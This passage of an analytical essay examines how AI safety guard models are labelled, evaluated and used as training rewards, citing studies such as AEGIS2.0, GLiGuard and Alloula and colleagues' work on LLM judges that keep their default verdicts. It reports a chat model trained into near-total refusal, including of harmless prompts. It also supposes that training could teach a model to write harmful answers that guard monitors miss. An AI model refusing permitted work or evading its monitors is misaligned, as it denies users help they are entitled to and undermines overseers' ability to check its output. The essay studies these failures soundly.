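Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury for AEGIS2.0 by its agreement with WildGuard, so WildGuard influenced the dataset even though it supplied none of the labels. They explain that licensing restrictions stopped them from using WildGuard itself as the labeller.

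The licence kept WildGuard's labels out of AEGIS2.0, but the team still used WildGuard to help choose which models would do the labelling. This gave WildGuard much less influence than copying its labels would have, because the team could only choose among the juries of models it had tried and couldn't make any of them agree with WildGuard on a particular response. The jury also voted only on conversations that people had already marked unsafe.

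AEGIS2.0's test set might still favour WildGuard. WildGuard outscored Llama Guard 3 by 17.8 points (83.5% to 65.7%) on the test set's responses, where the jury decided many of the labels, but by only 4.6 points on its prompts, where people decided them. A jury that leaned towards WildGuard would produce this pattern. However, WildGuard also led by 16.5 points on BeaverTails' responses, which people labelled, so the team's choice of jury may explain little of the gap.

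### How a model's labels became "human-annotated"

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a very small guard model (0.3 billion parameters) trained on WildGuard's training set. They say they used its labels for prompt safety, response safety and refusal without modification, and call those labels "human-annotated". That description contradicts WildGuard's own paper and the earlier AEGIS2.0 paper, whose comparison of datasets correctly marks WildGuard's training set as not labelled by people.

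The GLiGuard team used GPT-4.1 to add labels for harm category and jailbreak tactic to the unsafe examples. They rightly warn that these labels are weaker evidence because a model produced them, but the same is true of the labels they believed came from humans.

GPT-4.1 was also given the existing safety label and only had to pick a category. If GPT-4 had wrongly labeled a prompt unsafe, GPT-4.1 had no real opportunity to correct the error, and the prompt kept the wrong label and gained a harm category.

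The added labels also affect which texts the guard flags. GLiGuard flags a text whenever it predicts any category of harm, even if its main classifier labels the text safe. This rule raised its average F1 on five prompt tests from 87.0% to 87.7%, but lowered its score on OpenAI's moderation test from 73.0% to 69.0%.

The mistaken description doesn't change how well GLiGuard works, but it could mislead a company that wants a guard trained on human judgement. It could also lead a researcher comparing guards trained on human labels with those trained on automatic labels to put GLiGuard in the wrong group.

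### Does a written policy prevent this?

Developers can give the labelling model a written safety policy to apply. This keeps the model's own judgments about safety out of the labels only if the model follows the policy even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on ten general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three guard models. The main test used 779 human-written prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators had recorded which of five categories each prompt touched on, and whether it was neutral information or something more severe. This let the researchers work out the correct label under any combination of rules without relabeling the prompts.

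Each model judged the prompts under several sets of rules:

- The standard policy counted only severe content as unsafe.
- One altered policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Another made even neutral information in any category unsafe, such as a question about where to find help with self-harm.
- In one condition, the models received no definition of "unsafe" at all.

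Removing the definition barely changed accuracy, which stayed within about two percentage points of the standard policy's on every dataset. The models evidently had a similar definition already.

When the policies changed, the models mostly kept their old verdicts. To follow the new policies, they needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Even the 5% may overstate how well they adapted, because it includes verdicts changed in the wrong direction.

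The models could follow unusual instructions that didn't conflict with their default safety judgments. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most classified texts about sports and other subjects with over 95% accuracy. But when this rule required them to label harmful prompts safe, the Claude models and a small Cohere model got between 15% and 45% of those prompts wrong.

### Calling the classes 1 and 2

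The researchers then removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked each model to sort the prompts into class 1 or class 2, keeping the categories and rules the same. Under the altered policies, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, but still fewer than the rules required.

Alloula and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose a model's training makes it 99 times as likely to call a certain request unsafe as safe, and the new policy counts as evidence of 20 to 1 for "safe". These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a clear instruction can fail:

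odds of "unsafe" = 99 × 1/20 ≈ 5

The model still classifies the request as unsafe, with a probability of about 83%. If the classes are named 1 and 2, its training doesn't favor either one, so the odds start at 1. They then fall to 1/20, and the model follows the policy.

More changed verdicts don't always mean more correct ones. Across the study's datasets there are ten comparisons between the two sets of names under altered rules, and the neutral names improved accuracy in eight. The largest gain was from 57.5% to 68.1%, for the multilingual prompts when the self-harm and sexual content rules changed. But for responses in the same languages, under the rule that made neutral information unsafe, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing. (These figures average the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.)

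The altered rules were also extreme, since few companies would forbid a question about where to find help. The study doesn't show whether smaller changes would be easier for a model to follow, because they conflict less with its training, or easier for it to overlook.

### What this means for automatic labels

Models are therefore least reliable as labellers where a developer's policy is most distinctive. Suppose a bank has 100,000 examples to label, and its rules differ from the usual idea of safety on 15,000 of them. If the labelling models adjust only 5,000 verdicts to fit the bank's rules, at least 10,000 labels will be wrong. The error rate would be at least 10% overall, but at least 67% on the examples where the bank's rules differ. A guard trained on these labels would mostly learn the labellers' usual policy on those examples.

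Adding more labelling models won't help if they share the same tendencies. And if a human-labelled validation set has few examples where the written rules and the models' default standards lead to different labels, the models' labels can closely match the human ones even if the models didn't apply the rules.

The developer can check whether the policy affects the models' labels by having them label the same examples with and without it. If the results are nearly identical, either the models' labels already matched the policy or the policy has no effect on them. Reversing one rule and labelling again would show which. The developer can also try neutral class names and keep them if they bring the labels closer to the human ones.

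Choosing the labellers that agree best with people doesn't solve the problem. In the study, models' accuracy had no consistent relationship with how readily they followed a changed policy. GPT-5.2 was among the models that did so most readily, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least ready to do so. Accuracy rankings also varied by language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge in Korean but ranked seventh in Japanese.

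On English prompts that used slang from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the slang to the models' instructions raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Explaining unfamiliar terms in the labelling instructions is therefore likely to help, even if redefining what counts as harmful has little effect.

Qwen probably had to steer its labellers less than the bank would, because the same company wrote the policy and trained the labellers. But a written rule can leave a lot for the labeller to decide. Qwen's policy has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", which it defines as deliberately creating or spreading false information about governments, historical events or public figures. The heading is much broader than the definition. The labeller also has to decide which statements about a government are false, and a group of Qwen models did this for the automatically labelled examples.

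### Guards and benchmarks that follow different policies

Existing guards already differ in the policies they have learned, as Qwen's results on two tests of prompt classification show. One is the test set of Aegis, NVIDIA's earlier dataset, which is strict about borderline prompts, and the other is OpenAI's more permissive moderation test. The scores are F1:

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI's moderation test |
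|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 90.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 69.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 91.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose mode | 76.0% | 81.3% |

WildGuard scores 20 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 8 points lower on OpenAI's test, so these results don't show that either guard is better. Qwen3Guard shows the same split within a single model, scoring like WildGuard in strict mode and like ShieldGemma in loose mode.

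Zaratiana and colleagues looked at individual disagreements between GLiGuard and the test labels. In OpenAI's test, the prompts they examined that were labeled unsafe but that GLiGuard classified as safe were all first-person accounts of injury or self-harm. In one, the writer describes falling off a bicycle and bending two fingers back. The researchers consider such cases a matter of policy, with no clear consensus.

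Other disputed labels look like plain mistakes. One test prompt that asks for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, is labelled "unsafe". Rao and colleagues had models write such questions as harmless examples.

The GLiGuard paper attributes many of its guard's apparent errors to doubtful test labels, which seems fair for the examples it prints. But correcting only the labels that a guard disagrees with has the same bias as the GPT-4 recheck of WildGuard's test set, because every correction moves the test towards the guard's verdicts.

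### When a guard trains another model

Training can also pass a guard model's definition of safety on to a chatbot. Qwen used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Qwen tried two rewards. The simpler one, based only on safety, was 1 if the guard rated both the model's reasoning and its final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" text therefore scored 0. A refusal nearly always scores 1 under this rule, so training with it does not encourage more useful answers.

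The other reward also used a separate model that scores helpfulness:

| What the guard detects | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer | The helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower |
| A refusal | The helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower |
| Neither | The helpfulness score |

Suppose a model gets a harmful request. A detailed unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 6 receives a reward of −10. A flat refusal with a score of −1 receives −5, and a safe answer that offers some other help and has a score of 2 receives 2. The model does best by being useful without being unsafe, and a refusal is normally better than an unsafe answer.

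Qwen tested the results on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. It sensibly avoided using Qwen3Guard to grade a model that Qwen3Guard had trained. A large Qwen model and WildGuard each judged how many answers were safe, and WildGuard also counted refusals. These are the results when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to the Qwen judge | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
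|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Combined reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The safety-only reward produced a model that refused almost everything. If its refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, it must have refused at least 134 of the 210 harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one. The combined reward brought refusals below their original level and still made the model much safer by both measures.

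The measured improvement in safety depends on which model judges the answers. After training with the combined reward, the Qwen judge rated 13.5% of answers unsafe, about seven times WildGuard's 1.9%. Before training, the Qwen judge's figure was about one and a half times WildGuard's. The share of answers rated unsafe fell by about three quarters with the Qwen judge and by 95% with WildGuard. Qwen's summary of the experiment gives the WildGuard figures.

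Either the Qwen judge flags many harmless answers, or WildGuard misses many harmful ones. Training may have taught the model to write harmful answers that guard models miss, in which case WildGuard would rate the model as safer than it is. Training may also have removed the obvious cases, on which the two judges agreed, and left the borderline ones. Qwen reports no human labels for these answers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

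The Qwen judge isn't fully independent either, since an earlier version of the same model helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. It was still stricter than the guard and didn't approve everything the guard had rewarded, but it could miss any harm that Qwen's models generally fail to recognise.

Using a guard as a reward makes its mistakes harder to undo than using it as a filter. If a filter wrongly blocks questions about locks, the operator can change the threshold or replace the guard. But a model trained with a reward that wrongly penalises answers to those questions learns to avoid the subject, and replacing the guard later won't change that. A harmful answer that the guard rates safe can also receive as much reward as a truly safe one. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards were weakest on the harmful requests that the protected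 model answers.

### Guards that read a policy when they are used

A developer can train a guard to apply whatever policy it receives, instead of training it on a single policy. There is clear demand for this. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) says that providers' built-in policies are typically vague and outside users' control. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that read policies, lists five guards that accept a user's rules, but says that most others are largely limited to predefined categories.

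Llama Guard has always taken its rules as part of its input, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested each version on a single set of categories. High scores under those categories don't show how well the guard would apply different ones.

The best-known guard of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Anyone can download it, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers who use the model write a policy with its own categories, definitions and thresholds. The model reasons about each text under that policy before giving a verdict.

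Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test and 79–80% on ToxicChat. In loose mode, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 81.3% and 82.8% on the same tests. A general model that reads a policy can therefore roughly match a much smaller specialised guard, but it takes more computing time. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

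Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the model on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgements, so someone's labels still determined what counted as a correct reading of those policies. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was also one of the 13 judges that, on average, barely changed their verdicts in the study by Alloula and colleagues. The other two guards in that study did noticeably badly even on the rule about ball sports, possibly because their safety training was so narrow.

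Training data can make a guard rely more on the policy. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards for AI agents on 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples keep the record of what an agent did and change the policy. For example, emailing a document outside the company may violate one policy and comply with another. When the same record appears with both labels, the guard can't label both correctly without using the policy. This applies the idea of pairing similar safe and unsafe prompts to the rules. Other examples keep the policy and change what the agent did.

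The team compared its 4-billion-parameter guard with others on two tests, both of which supply a different policy with each example:

| Guard | Accuracy on AdaGuard's own test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| DynaGuard, 4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard, 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |

Qwen3Guard caught only 27.4% of violations on AdaGuard's test and 1.9% on DynaBench, because it used only its own categories. This is a hard test for it, since many of the rules concern things like company procedures, which Qwen never trained it to judge.

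The AdaGuard models began as copies of Qwen3Guard. With further training, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 30 points on one test and 20 on the other, so Qwen3Guard's rigidity came from its training data, not from a limit of the underlying model. The size of the gain on AdaGuard's own test is less certain, because the test examples came from the same process as the training data. The DynaGuard models did best on DynaBench, which their own developers built. Neither guard has been shown to read policies well on examples that differ in style from its developers' own.

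Ghosh and colleagues found a smaller effect with simpler data. They added 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot must stay on an assigned topic to the guard's training data, then tested the guard on four kinds of content its training policy didn't cover. F1 rose on all four, including from 89.5% to 94.1% on medical advice and from 72.2% to 74.8% on financial advice. Learning to follow one kind of written restriction apparently helps a guard follow others.

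### What model labels have in their favour

Human labels also depend on the annotators' viewpoint. All 12 AEGIS2.0 annotators lived in the United States, though their ethnic and religious backgrounds varied. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a guard trained on their labels may reflect some cultures' norms more than others'. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol would be unacceptable in many Arabic-speaking countries but ordinary elsewhere, and that China restricts online evangelism. American annotators could misjudge requests on either topic as easily as an American model could.

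Replacing models with people therefore replaces one viewpoint with another. But a developer can recruit annotators from the places where a guard will operate, and choosing models from different companies may not provide the same variety. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on one widely used list of 13 hazards, and Alloula and colleagues suggest that their judges needed no definition because of such shared policies.

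Another advantage of automatic labelling is that the instructions have to be written down, so anyone with access to them can object to a rule. In March 2026, OpenAI published rules for protecting teenagers, written as instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. Parents and researchers can examine these rules in a way that they can't examine the habits of a team of annotators. Even if they approve of the rules, they still need to check that the model applies them.

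Automatic labels are also much easier to replace than human ones. If a law changes or a company revises its policy, the developer can rerun the labellers on the affected categories, whereas relabelling a large dataset by hand would take months. This helps only if the labellers follow the revised policy. To check this, the developer should compare the old and new labels on examples where the two policies differ, and have people review some of them.

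To remake the labels, the developer needs a record, for each example, of every labeller's name, version and vote, the instructions and policy version it received, and whether a person checked the result. If one labeller misread a rule, the developer can then find the affected votes and redo only those. Publishing the record with the dataset would also let the next team see which examples GPT-4 had labelled instead of a person.
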